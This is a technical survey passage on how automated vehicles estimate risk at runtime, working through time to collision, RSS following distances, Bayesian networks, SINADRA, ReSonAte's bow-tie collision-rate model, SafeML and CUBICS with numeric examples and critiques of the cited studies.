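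Checking the trajectory itself requires a separate component, such as the validation layer that Waymo described in 2025. Intel's researchers use the distance formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for this check. Such a check works for any planner, learned or not, but it needs the positions and speeds of other road users. A purely end-to-end network does not supply them, so the vehicle needs a second perception system, and the planner's safety then depends on how well the vehicle can monitor that system.

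## How a vehicle estimates the risk of the current situation

Schneider and colleagues identify three steps that every method of dynamic risk assessment shares:

1. Choose which features of the situation to observe, such as the distance to the car in front.
2. Project those features into the future under some assumption, for example that both cars keep their speed.
3. Rate the projected outcome, whether as a number, a risk class or a plain verdict of safe or dangerous.

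Engineers decide during design what the vehicle observes, how it projects the situation forward, and how it rates the risk. The simplest methods use only distances and speeds and project them with simple physics equations. Others add knowledge about how people behave, or use a trained network to do both the projection and the rating.

### Time to collision

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed. For a car at distance *d* behind another, with the gap closing at speed Δ*v*,

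TTC = *d* / Δ*v*

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 30 m behind a car driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The gap shrinks by 5 m every second, so the time to collision (TTC) is 6 seconds. In the ISO standard for forward collision mitigation systems, TTC thresholds determine whether and how a car should intervene (Feth, Akram and colleagues, 2018, *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*).

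The assumption of constant speed is also the weakness of TTC. If both cars drove at 20 m/s, the gap would never close and the TTC would be infinite, even with only 5 m between them. An extended version includes *a*, the rate at which the closing speed grows:

TTC = (√(Δ*v*² + 2*ad*) − Δ*v*) / *a*

If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², the TTC in the example falls from 6 to 2.8 seconds. But this version of the TTC changes only once the braking has begun.

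### The following distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) allows for hard braking before it happens. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They start from the observation that no car can rule out every accident, since on a busy motorway others can always hit it. Their aim is that the automated car never causes one. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

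*d*ₘᵢₙ = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*a*ₐ*ρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*ₐ)² / (2*b*ᵣ) − *v*f² / (2*b*f)

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula allows for the rear car accelerating at up to *a*ₐ during that time, then braking at *b*ᵣ or harder. The front car brakes at *b*f at most. The first three terms are therefore the longest distance the rear car might need to stop, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car might stop.

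For the same two cars, we assume a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The four terms are 10 m, 0.25 m, 55.1 m and 14.1 m, which gives a safe distance of about 51 m. The actual gap is only 30 m, so RSS classifies the situation as dangerous, although a TTC of 6 seconds looks comfortable. After its response time, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped.

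Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always responds this way will never hit the vehicle ahead, provided that vehicle does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. To keep the calculation small, the car can apply the rule to each surrounding vehicle separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits.

Whether the gap counts as safe depends heavily on the parameters. If engineers require the rear car to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance falls to 24 m and the 30 m gap is acceptable. If they assume that the front car could stop instantly, the distance rises to 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this assumption would treat every car ahead as stationary and make normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set the values, possibly with different values for wet or icy roads.

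### What distances and speeds leave out

Suppose a child is on the pavement beside a parked car, 15 m ahead of an automated car driving at 52 km/h. The child is standing still and is not in the automated car's path, so the time to collision (TTC) is infinite. Most human drivers would slow down anyway, and would slow down more if they saw a ball.

RSS includes a rule about taking care where visibility is limited. But engineers fix its parameters in advance, so it requires the same caution for a child chasing a ball as for an adult waiting for a bus. Schneider and colleagues also object that neither measure uses knowledge about how road users affect one another. A cyclist approaching a parked van will probably swerve into the lane, although the cyclist's current speed and direction don't indicate this.

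### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent this kind of knowledge. Each node is a variable, such as whether the child is playing. An arrow from one node to another means the first influences the second, and the second node has a table of its probabilities for each value of the first. When the vehicle observes one variable, it uses the rules of probability to update its estimates of the others.

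A network for the child could have three nodes: whether the child is playing, whether the camera detects a ball, and whether the child steps into the road in the next two seconds. The first influences the other two, but the vehicle cannot observe it directly. The following numbers are hypothetical.

| | If the child is playing | If the child is not playing |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any evidence | 20% | 80% |
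| Camera detects a ball | 60% | 5% |
| Child steps into the road | 10% | 1% |

Before the vehicle checks for a ball, the probability that the child steps out is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 2.8 percent. Now the camera detects a ball. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the child is playing rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

and the probability of stepping out rises to 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.01, or about 7.8 percent. If the camera detects no ball, the same calculation gives 1.9 percent. The child has not moved in either case, so the TTC is still infinite.

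The vehicle must combine this probability with the consequences to estimate the risk. In the stopping-distance example, a car driving at 52 km/h on a dry road hit a pedestrian at about 32 km/h after recognising them 15 m away. A 7.8 percent chance of that outcome is clearly unacceptable. In less obvious cases, someone has to decide what counts as unsafe, which *Survey of Bayesian Networks Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) identifies as the main problem in evaluating an autonomous vehicle's risk.

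Engineers can read and question every number in such tables, which they cannot do with the weights of a neural network. But the tables can become large. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations, and many of these rarely occur in recorded traffic. Designers therefore have to keep the number of arrows small or fill the gaps with expert judgment.

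Physical measures can also serve as evidence in a Bayesian network. *Enhancing Safety Standards in Automated Systems Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2025) uses a dynamic Bayesian network, which carries its conclusions from one moment to the next, to predict when other vehicles will change lanes. The network combines the vehicles' positions, sideways speeds, distances and time to collision (TTC). In the paper's comparison, it reduced crashes more than conventional approaches did, especially at high speed, and was competitive with them at low speed.

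### SINADRA

Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment), a complete risk estimator built around Bayesian networks. They argued that earlier methods ignored the knowledge about surroundings that human drivers use and gave engineers no systematic way to assure them during design. Their proposal includes a process for building and checking the networks for different operational design domains.

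Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, turned the idea into open-source Python software with four steps. The two cars from the RSS example can illustrate them, again with hypothetical probabilities:

1. *Detect the class of situation.* The automated car is following another car towards a pedestrian crossing, and this class determines which knowledge is relevant.
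2. *Predict the other driver's intention.* A Bayesian network takes in clues such as a person waiting at the kerb. It might give a 20 percent probability that the front car will brake hard, compared with 2 percent on an empty road.
3. *Generate trajectories.* The software converts the possible intentions into a distribution of paths and speeds for the front car.
4. *Assess the risk.* It compares these trajectories with the automated car's own motion. With a gap of 30 m and braking of only 4 m/s², the automated car would hit a front car that braked at 8 m/s², so the situation near the crossing receives a higher rating than the one on the empty road.

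Both situations have the same gap, speeds, TTC and RSS distance. SINADRA distinguishes them by using the causes of braking, which are often visible before the front car slows down, so it can detect the risk earlier than a method that relies on the slowdown itself.

The output is a risk class for a behaviour the vehicle is considering, such as continuing at its present speed. Schneider and colleagues describe the software as a monitor that runs alongside the normal driving function. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) goes further by feeding the predicted behaviour directly into the controller.

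In their proof of concept, Reich and colleagues used the software to estimate the risk of a front vehicle braking in the CARLA simulator. This demonstrates every step on one common hazard, but the test is much simpler than ordinary traffic. Patel reports in a doctoral thesis defended in December 2024, *Learning-based Dynamic Risk Indicators (LADRI) for Risk Prediction in Automated Driving Systems*, that the developers were still working to quantify the gain over simpler methods. Patel also doubts that SINADRA can yet handle complex interactions at junctions or predict pedestrians' intentions accurately, which are the situations where context should help most.

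### Risk estimators that learn from data

Developers can train a model to rate the risk of a situation instead of specifying by hand how a ball or a crossing affects it. What the model learns depends on who or what supplied the correct ratings for training.

Feth and colleagues trained a network to estimate risk directly from stereo camera images, using traffic from the computer game Grand Theft Auto V. They calculated the target risk with a formula based on *time headway*, the distance to another vehicle divided by one's own speed. In the earlier example, this is 30 m divided by 20 m/s, or 1.5 seconds. Time headway treats the other vehicle as stationary and so overstates the risk, but the researchers wanted a simple measure that would produce many critical examples.

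A situation counted as critical if the time headway was below 1.5 seconds. The following results cover all 106,170 situations, including those used for training.

| | Critical situations | Uncritical situations |
|---|---|---|
| Network rated as critical | 67,052 | 19,069 |
| Network rated as uncritical | 9,737 | 10,312 |

The network was right in 72.9 percent of cases. But 72.3 percent of the situations were critical, so a program that always answered "critical" would have done almost as well. The network recognized 87 percent of the critical situations, but it also classified 65 percent of the non-critical ones as critical. Feth and colleagues judge it far from usable where safety depends on it. They attribute many of the errors to vehicles right beside the car, which the formula included but the camera could not see. These vehicles often produced the highest ratings.

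LADRI, the subject of Patel's thesis, rates severity and controllability on the ISO 26262 scales while the vehicle drives. An early version, described in *LADRI* (Patel and Liggesmeyer, 2024), used neural networks to produce the ratings from sensor data. Patel and Liggesmeyer simulated a car that accelerated or braked without cause and reported that the ratings changed with the danger. They acknowledged that the networks could not provide reasons for their ratings.

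The thesis reports the accuracy of several kinds of model on a simulated motorway. Combinations of decision trees matched 99.9 percent of the correct ratings for both severity and controllability, while a neural network matched 91 percent for severity and 87 percent for controllability. However, the correct ratings came from a fixed rule with thresholds on TTC, the RSS distance and the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. For example, a TTC below 5 seconds always meant the highest severity. Because the models received these three quantities among their inputs, their accuracy mainly shows that they could recover the rule. Decision trees are particularly well suited to this task because they also use thresholds.

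The rule itself is also doubtful, so a model's agreement with these ratings is weak evidence that it can recognise danger. The RSS formula gives the distance a car needs, so a larger value should mean more danger, but Patel's table treats larger values as safer. Applied as written, the rule would give two cars standing in a queue the highest severity. Patel's discussion of the results treats the quantity as the actual gap between the cars, so the software may have used that instead. In one test the road was so slippery that a car could brake at only about 3 m/s², but the thesis lists 3.8 m/s² as a fixed minimum in the formula.

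*Uncertainty-Aware Vision-based Risk Object Identification via Conformal Risk Tube Prediction* (Fu and Chen, 2026) uses human judgment as its target. Fu and Chen built about 1,000 scenarios in CARLA, many with several hazards at once, and had people mark when each hazard began and ended. From three successive camera images, their network gives every nearby object a risk score for each of the next eight time steps, or about two seconds. It also places "phantom" objects in hidden areas, so it can assign a risk to somebody who might emerge from behind a truck.

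They then calibrate the scores with conformal prediction, which the autoencoder monitor in the previous section used for images. On scenarios held back from training, they measure how far the scores typically are from the correct answer, 0 for safe or 1 for risky. If that error is 0.3 at the chosen confidence level, the system treats scores of 0.7 or more as risky, scores of 0.3 or less as safe, and anything between as uncertain. Each type of hazard has its own calibration.

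The predicted period of risk fully covered the true period for 85 percent of the hazardous objects in scenarios with one hazard, and for 83 percent in scenarios with several. Hidden hazards were the hardest type, which is a problem in cases such as the child behind a parked car.

Fu and Chen also tested whether the scores could reduce unnecessary braking alerts. In scenarios with one hazard, a simple rule that raised an alert for any object within 10 m produced 43 alerts on average, when there should have been only 16. Requiring a high risk score as well reduced the number of alerts to 24. Wrong decisions (unnecessary plus missed alerts) fell from 29 to 16. If both counts use the same time steps, these figures imply that missed alerts rose from about 1 to between 4 and 5. Fu and Chen conclude that their method reduces nuisance braking without compromising safety, but the additional missed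 alerts count against that conclusion.

### Who monitors the risk estimator?

A learned risk estimator seems to need a runtime monitor, as the perception networks do, and if that monitor is also a neural network, it may need its own monitor.

Developers can stop this regress by limiting the estimator's authority. Feth and colleagues would use theirs only to supplement more conservative methods, adding a camera-based estimate to calculations from radar and lidar. The layered architecture of Schneider and colleagues limits learned models in a similar way.

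If the estimator may only raise the risk rating that a physical measure gives, its errors can cause needless braking, which is a nuisance and sometimes endangers the traffic behind, but they can never prevent a necessary stop. The drawback is that the estimator also cannot allow the car to drive at 52 km/h where a fixed rule would allow only 39. For that, the vehicle would have to trust low estimates, and a wrong low estimate can injure someone.

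Whether a learned estimator is worth this trouble depends on what it adds. A vehicle could calculate LADRI's three thresholds directly and would then only have to monitor the inputs to the calculation. A learned estimator is easier to justify in Fu and Chen's case, since no formula expresses how worrying a scene looks to a person. But without a formula, a monitor has no independent result to compare with the network's output, so it has to rely on indirect signs, such as an image unlike the training data.

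Conformal calibration reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Fu and Chen's calibration scenarios all come from one simulator, so the method's guarantee may not hold on real roads. Bayesian networks have a similar weakness when developers estimate the tables from data, because a table based on one city may be wrong in another. But an expert can inspect the table and notice an implausible entry.

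### Every estimate depends on perception

Like the capability assessment, a risk estimate depends on the accuracy of its inputs. In the TTC example, the front car drives at 15 m/s. If perception reports 18 m/s, the closing speed appears to be 2 m/s instead of 5, and the estimated TTC rises from 6 seconds to 15. Both of Intel's checks missed a lasting speed error of this size. The RSS distance is less sensitive to this error, falling from 51 m to 45 m, but it can't be calculated if perception misses the front car altogether.

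Fu and Chen measured this dependence for their method. When they replaced the simulator's exact object positions with the output of a real detector, the share of hazards whose risk period the method fully covered fell by 7 percentage points when there was one hazard and by 10 when there were several. The share fell more for the competing methods in every case.

For the child beside the parked car, a perception failure can make the estimate worse than having no ball detector. If low sun blinds the camera so that it cannot detect a ball, a missing detection is no evidence about the child, and the correct probability of stepping out is still 2.8 percent. But the Bayesian network receives "no ball detected" and lowers its estimate to 1.9 percent, because its table is still based on a camera that detects a playing child's ball 60 percent of the time. To avoid this mistake, the network needs a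 further input from a runtime monitor that indicates whether the camera's output can be trusted at that moment.

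## How monitor outputs enter a risk model

In the case of the child beside the parked car, engineers can correct the Bayesian network by adding one variable for whether low sun has blinded the camera. A runtime monitor supplies the probability of blinding, and the network's table gives a blinded camera no chance of detecting a ball. If the probability of blinding is zero, "no ball detected" lowers the probability that the child steps out from 2.8 to 1.9 percent, as before. If blinding is certain, the probability that the child steps out stays at 2.8 percent, and if blinding is 50 percent likely, it falls to about 2.4 percent.

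This corrects the prediction of what the child will do. But a blinded camera also makes the car less likely to brake if the child steps out, and that effect can be much larger. The correction multiplies the prediction by 1.5, whereas a car that overlooks 30 percent of pedestrians instead of 5 percent is six times as likely to fail. A risk model therefore has to convert the monitor's output into a probability that the vehicle will handle a threat.

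### Bow-tie diagrams

ReSonAte, a framework from Vanderbilt University (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), makes this conversion. It builds on bow-tie diagrams, which safety engineers already used to analyse hazards during design.

In a bow-tie diagram, lines from the threats on the left meet at the top event in the middle and spread out again to the consequences on the right, forming the shape of a bow tie. Threats are everyday events that could lead to an accident, and the top event is the point at which the system loses control of the hazard. Preventive barriers on the left-hand lines keep a threat from becoming the top event, and recovery barriers on the right-hand lines keep the top event from causing harm.

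The diagram for Vanderbilt's simulated car has these parts:

- *Threats*: a pedestrian crosses the road, or another vehicle is in the car's path.
- *Preventive barrier*: the driving network, which uses camera images, slows the car in time.
- *Top event*: the car approaches the obstruction at an unsafe speed.
- *Recovery barrier*: an emergency braking system, which uses radar, overrides the network.
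- *Consequence*: the car collides with the obstruction.

Conventional bow-tie diagrams are fixed, and their probabilities mostly come from experts. In ReSonAte, every threat rate and every barrier's success probability depends on the current state, which consists of known faults, environmental conditions and runtime monitor outputs.

Hartsell and colleagues also restrict the diagram to exactly one top event, the only point where lines may join or split. This keeps the calculation short but leaves out accidents in which events interact, such as a swerve around a pedestrian that puts the car in front of a lorry. The researchers acknowledge that the diagrams describe only linear chains, which they consider sufficient for many common hazards.

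### The collision rate

Each barrier stops some of the threats that reach it. For one threat *t* and barriers *b*₁ to *bₙ*, the rate of the consequence *c* in state *s* is

*R*(*c* | *s*) = *R*(*t* | *s*) × (1 − *P*(*b*₁ | *s*)) × … × (1 − *P*(*bₙ* | *s*))

where *P*(*b* | *s*) is the probability that a barrier succeeds. If there are several threats, the model adds up their contributions.

As an invented example, suppose a car in a city meets 2 threats a minute. Its driving network handles 95 percent of them, and emergency braking handles 90 percent of the rest. The estimated collision rate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.01 a minute. A monitor then reports that the camera images look unfamiliar, and the risk model lowers the network's success probability to 70 percent. The estimated rate rises sixfold to 2 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.06 a minute, although the traffic and the brakes have not changed.

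ReSonAte uses the formula 1 − e^(−*λt*) to convert a collision rate *λ* into the probability of at least one collision within time *t*. In the example, the probability of a collision within one minute rises from 1.0 to 5.8 percent.

The result is a rate in collisions per minute, which engineers can compare with a limit. Hartsell and colleagues give each event a fixed severity class, and each class has a maximum acceptable rate. A collision at 10 km/h therefore counts as much as one at 50 km/h, and slowing down reduces the estimated risk only to the extent that it makes a barrier more likely to succeed. They list modeling changes in severity as future work.

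### From a monitor's score to a success probability

The equation is simple, but someone has to find out how often the driving network succeeds for each output of the monitors. Hartsell and colleagues measured this in the simulator CARLA:

1. They removed every threat except a slow or stopped vehicle ahead, and made it appear once in each run.
2. They varied the weather and camera faults over 300 runs.
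3. They counted a run as a success if the network slowed the car in time, and as a failure if the top event occurred.
4. For each yes-or-no variable, such as whether a detector reports a blurred camera, they calculated the success probability as (successes + 1) / (runs + 2). This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, avoids false certainty. Ten successes in ten runs give 92 percent, not 100.
5. For the monitor's score, which can take any value, they fitted an S-shaped curve.

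They reused the result for pedestrians because the network seemed about equally good at recognising pedestrians and vehicles.

The score comes from an autoencoder monitor with conformal prediction and a martingale, similar to Cai and Koutsoukos's. The same group gives the fitted curve in a follow-up, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*. For a score *m*, the success probability before any adjustment for camera faults is

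*P* = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−0.049(*m* − 5.754)))

| Monitor's score | Success probability of the driving network |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 1% |

In the follow-up, the monitor uses a score of 20 as the threshold for classifying an image as out-of-distribution. If the risk model received only this classification, scores of 19 and 21 would lead to very different estimates. With the curve as input instead, the success probabilities are 34 and 32 percent.

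The network's success also depends on six yes-or-no variables, the outputs of a blur detector and an occlusion detector for each of three cameras. These have 64 possible combinations, so 300 runs would provide an average of fewer than five examples of each. Hartsell and colleagues therefore fit each variable separately, divide each resulting success probability by the overall success rate of about 40 percent, and multiply the estimate by each ratio. They report that the network succeeded in 27 percent of cases when the right camera was blurred and in 44 percent when it was not. A blurred right camera therefore multiplies the estimate by 0.27 / 0.40, or about 0.68. Partly covering a side camera made hardly any difference.

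Multiplying in this way assumes that the variables are independent, which is doubtful here. Ramakrishna and colleagues expected the autoencoder monitor to detect images with camera faults, among other unusual images, and it performed well on the test set as a whole. A blurred camera can therefore lower the estimate twice, once through the blur detector and again through the monitor's score. Schneider and colleagues warned of such double counting between the risk and capability assessments, but it can also happen within a single barrier.

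### How well the estimates matched collisions

To validate the model, Hartsell and colleagues used 46 scenes with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water, apparently including a few they had also used for fitting. They added faults such as overexposed, blurred or partly covered images. For six scenes, ordered from mild to severe, they compared the estimated collision rate with the average number of collisions in 20 one-minute runs.

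| Scene | Estimated collisions per minute | Observed collisions per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

The estimates clearly follow the danger. The researchers also compared ReSonAte with a constant rate of 0.829 collisions a minute over 608 runs. They set the constant to the true average after the tests, an advantage that no real design-time estimate would have. The observed collisions were still about 26 trillion times as probable under ReSonAte's changing rates as under the constant one. This is very strong evidence that the estimates contain information, but the average gain per run is only about 5 percent, because much of what happens in one minute of driving is chance that no rate estimate can predict.

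Hartsell and colleagues point out that ReSonAte overestimates the risk when its estimate exceeds 1 collision a minute. Double counting of camera faults may contribute to this. The errors at the low end are more worrying because the car would then drive on with too much confidence. In the two mildest scenes the estimates were too low, and the line the researchers fitted to the estimates up to 1.0 has the same tendency:

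observed rate = 0.85 × estimated rate + 0.16

By this line, an estimate of 0.1 collisions a minute corresponds to about 0.24 in reality.

All these rates are also far higher than those of any vehicle on public roads, because the simulated car was a prototype that crashed nearly once a minute. That made failures easy to collect, but a good system fails so rarely that random simulations would yield almost no examples to fit. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore developed two search methods that look for more dangerous scenes near known ones. Of the scenes these methods generated, 83 and 92 percent were high-risk, compared with 56 to 71 percent for conventional sampling. However, the risk measure that guides the search includes ReSonAte's own estimate, so the search is less likely to find scenes that ReSonAte wrongly rates as safe.

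The risk calculation takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs are much slower. One processing cycle took 24 milliseconds with the driving network alone and 217 milliseconds with the monitors. A car at 52 km/h travels about 35 cm in 24 milliseconds and 3 m in 217 milliseconds. The researchers also smooth the estimate over 20 values, which would add several seconds of delay if each value took 217 milliseconds to calculate.

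The researchers applied the same method to a simulated underwater vehicle. The estimated probability of a collision rose to 25 percent when a thruster lost power and fell to 15 percent after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. The researchers had not yet checked these values against many runs. The Vanderbilt dissertation *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* includes the risk estimate in a larger framework that also detects broken design assumptions and chooses a control action to reduce the risk.

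### When barriers fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently. In the invented example, the unfamiliar images reduced the driving network's success to 70 percent but left emergency braking at 90 percent. Suppose heavy rain made the images unfamiliar and also reduced braking success to 60 percent. The collision rate is then 0.24 a minute (2 × 0.3 × 0.4), four times the earlier estimate of 0.06.

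ReSonAte can represent this case because Hartsell and colleagues assume independence only within a given state, and the amount of rain is part of the state. In their simulator, rain adds noise to the radar. The braking barrier succeeded in 83 percent of cases in the lightest rain, about 70 percent at medium levels and only 4 to 6 percent at the two heaviest levels. These figures may come from few runs, since Laplace's rule gives 83 percent for four successes in four runs as well as for nine in ten.

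The assumption fails when the barriers share a cause of failure that the state does not include. Ice on the front of the car, for example, can cover a camera and a radar at once. Suppose this happens during 20 percent of threats and has the same effects as the heavy rain.

| | Normal (80% of threats) | Iced sensors (20% of threats) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving network fails | 5% | 30% | 10% |
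| Emergency braking fails | 10% | 40% | 16% |
| Collisions per minute | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.056 |

If the car has no ice detector, the model can use only the average failure probabilities. It then estimates 2 × 0.10 × 0.16 = 0.032 collisions a minute, but the true average is 0.056. During the icy drives, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than seven.

ReSonAte's published equations contain the same error for a state known only with some probability. They average the rate of the top event over the possible states, average the failure probability of the recovery barrier separately, and multiply the two averages. Preserving the dependence between the barriers requires multiplying within each state before averaging. The error did not affect the CARLA tests because the simulator supplied the exact weather.

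Some evidence suggests that learned components fail together. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examines errors in neural networks that perform the same task and concludes that engineers cannot assume these errors are independent, even when the networks use different data sources. The finding does not apply directly to sensors as different as cameras and radar, so combining the two, as ReSonAte does, is a sensible precaution.

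*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its model, the driving policy fails more often after a perception failure, but this dependence has little effect on the accident rate. Perception failures are rare, so the policy causes more accidents when perception works than after it fails. In a bow-tie diagram, by contrast, a collision happens only if every barrier on the path fails, so every accident comes from a joint failure.

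### SafeML in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause as a variable with arrows to everything it affects. Arshadizadeh and colleagues used one to combine SafeML's output for a traffic sign with other information about the vehicle. Earlier safety designs for the same application used ConSerts, whose yes-or-no conditions cannot represent probabilities.

Their application is platooning, in which a human drives the lead vehicle and automated vehicles follow at short distances. Each follower recognises speed limit signs with a camera. In one of the cases the researchers list, the classifier mistakes a 30 km/h sign for a 60 km/h sign while the vehicle is driving at 40 km/h. The information passes through the system as follows:

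1. The classifier's answer sets the speed limit to 60 km/h.
2. The network compares this limit with the vehicle's speed and concludes that the vehicle is obeying it. In fact, the vehicle is 10 km/h too fast.
3. SafeML finds that the image differs from the training images of 60 km/h signs and flags it as out-of-distribution.
4. A variable called "speed check" combines the flag with the speed comparison, so obeying a sign counts for less if the sign is unreliable.
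5. Other variables describe the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the distance measurement. Both are satisfactory here.
6. The network calculates the probabilities of six system states, each with a recommended response.

| System state | Recommended response | Without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully safe | Drive normally | 42.5% | 2.4% |
| Safe with uncertainty | Continue with caution | 13.7% | 2.9% |
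| Warning | Drive cautiously | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Elevated risk | Slow down | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| High risk | Brake hard or use a fallback | 12.9% | 21.7% |
| Critical ML failure | Use a fallback | 4.1% | 54.1% |

Without SafeML, the most probable state is "fully safe", although the vehicle is speeding. With SafeML's flag, the probability of "critical ML failure" (ML is machine learning) rises from about 4 to 54 percent, and the vehicle switches to a simpler form of adaptive cruise control. The speed and distance variables show no problem, so the flag alone accounts for the change.

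The network receives only the recognised limit, the speed and the flag, so it cannot distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. The dark 70 km/h sign that the classifier mistook for a 60 km/h sign leads to the same probabilities, although that error would at worst make the vehicle drive too slowly.

Arshadizadeh and colleagues present 16 hand-picked cases in two tables, but these contain only four different sets of probabilities, which depend on whether SafeML raises a flag and whether the vehicle exceeds the recognised speed limit. When SafeML raises a flag, exceeding the limit lowers the probability of "critical ML failure" from 54 to 42 percent and raises that of "fully safe" from 2.4 to 3.0 percent. It is hard to see why speeding should make a vehicle safer, and experts should query the table entries that lead to this result.

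SafeML also flagged two 80 km/h signs that the classifier had read correctly, and both times "critical ML failure" became the most probable state. The researchers consider these false alarms acceptable because the fallback is safe and does not disrupt driving, which may be true for a single car. In a platoon, however, a vehicle that switches to ordinary cruise control generally has to increase its distance from the vehicle ahead, so the vehicles behind it must slow down too.

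As the classifier's errors become rarer, a larger share of the flags is unnecessary. In an invented example, SafeML flags 95 percent of misread signs and 3 percent of correctly read ones. If the classifier misreads one sign in 100, 24 percent of the flagged signs are misread. If it misreads one in 1,000, only 3 percent of them are. A vehicle with a better classifier should therefore react less strongly to the same flag. The Hull experiment does not include the error rates needed for this calculation.

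No one can check the 54 percent against events on the road either, because it is the probability of a state that the researchers define as "ML perception deemed unreliable", not of a misread sign or a collision. ReSonAte's estimates are easier to test because researchers can compare them with collision counts. Arshadizadeh and colleagues entered fixed distances and speeds and calculated the resulting probabilities, without simulating driving in a closed loop. Their results therefore show how strongly the flag affects the network, but not whether the reaction prevents collisions.

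### Adding the operational design domain

The Hull network includes SafeML's output but not the weather or light that may have caused it. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) of the Munich research institute fortiss connect uncertainty to the conditions of the operational design domain. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

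The method starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces its causes in a fault tree. This diagram breaks an event down into the events that could produce it, joined by "and" or "or". Each cause leads to measurable conditions, which the method divides into ranges. Rain, for example, is light below 0.25 cm an hour and heavy from 0.77 cm an hour.

Engineers then convert the fault tree into a Bayesian network. Every event becomes a variable, and the "and" and "or" connections become probability tables. For an "and", the probability is the product of the causes' probabilities, which again assumes the causes are independent unless engineers add the shared causes as variables. Experts set the initial values, and simulation data can refine them.

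The network also contains variables for three kinds of evidence about the object detector:

- *Training data*: how well the data covers the relevant situations.
- *Model uncertainty*: how much the detector's answers vary under Monte Carlo dropout.
- *Testing*: how closely the detector's output matched the correct answers in tests.

While driving, the car feeds the current weather, light, road type and speed into the network, which calculates how much confidence to place in the detector. If fog appears, that confidence can fall even if the detector's own uncertainty remains low. This could help with overconfident detectors, as long as engineers know that fog is a problem.

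The measure of data coverage is crude. It divides the number of relevant examples by the size of the dataset, so a thousand nearly identical pictures of one foggy car park would score well. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use decision trees to learn the limits of the operational design domain from simulations, but some of the resulting rules make little sense. In certain light conditions, they exclude a car driving at 50 km/h but admit one at 60 km/h if there is little rain. The researchers demonstrated the confidence calculation in changing weather in CARLA but did not report whether it predicted detection errors or collisions.

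### Separate evidence for each situation

All these models need to know how often a network fails in particular conditions. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes collecting this evidence separately for each learned component and each situation. It argues that a single Bayesian network for the whole vehicle is usually impractical, because engineers would have to model every relevant dependency and keep the model up to date.

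CUBICS divides the operational design domain into situations such as "foggy, dawn or dusk" and counts the component's successes *r* and failures *f* in each. It then calculates

success probability = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *f* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *f* + 2)

With these settings, the success probability is the same as under Laplace's rule in ReSonAte. The added uncertainty value indicates how much data the probability is based on. If the vehicle's situation is uncertain, CUBICS splits each observation among the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if the probability of rain is 80 percent, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

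Herd and colleagues tested a widely used type of object detector on 10,000 images from a public driving dataset. The results for people were:

| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

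A risk model that used the overall rate of 65 percent would greatly underestimate the risk in fog at dawn or dusk. But the 25 percent is based on only 22 people, and a model that received just this number would treat it the same as an estimate based on thousands of observations. Including the uncertainty shows engineers that they need to collect more data or exclude the situation for now.

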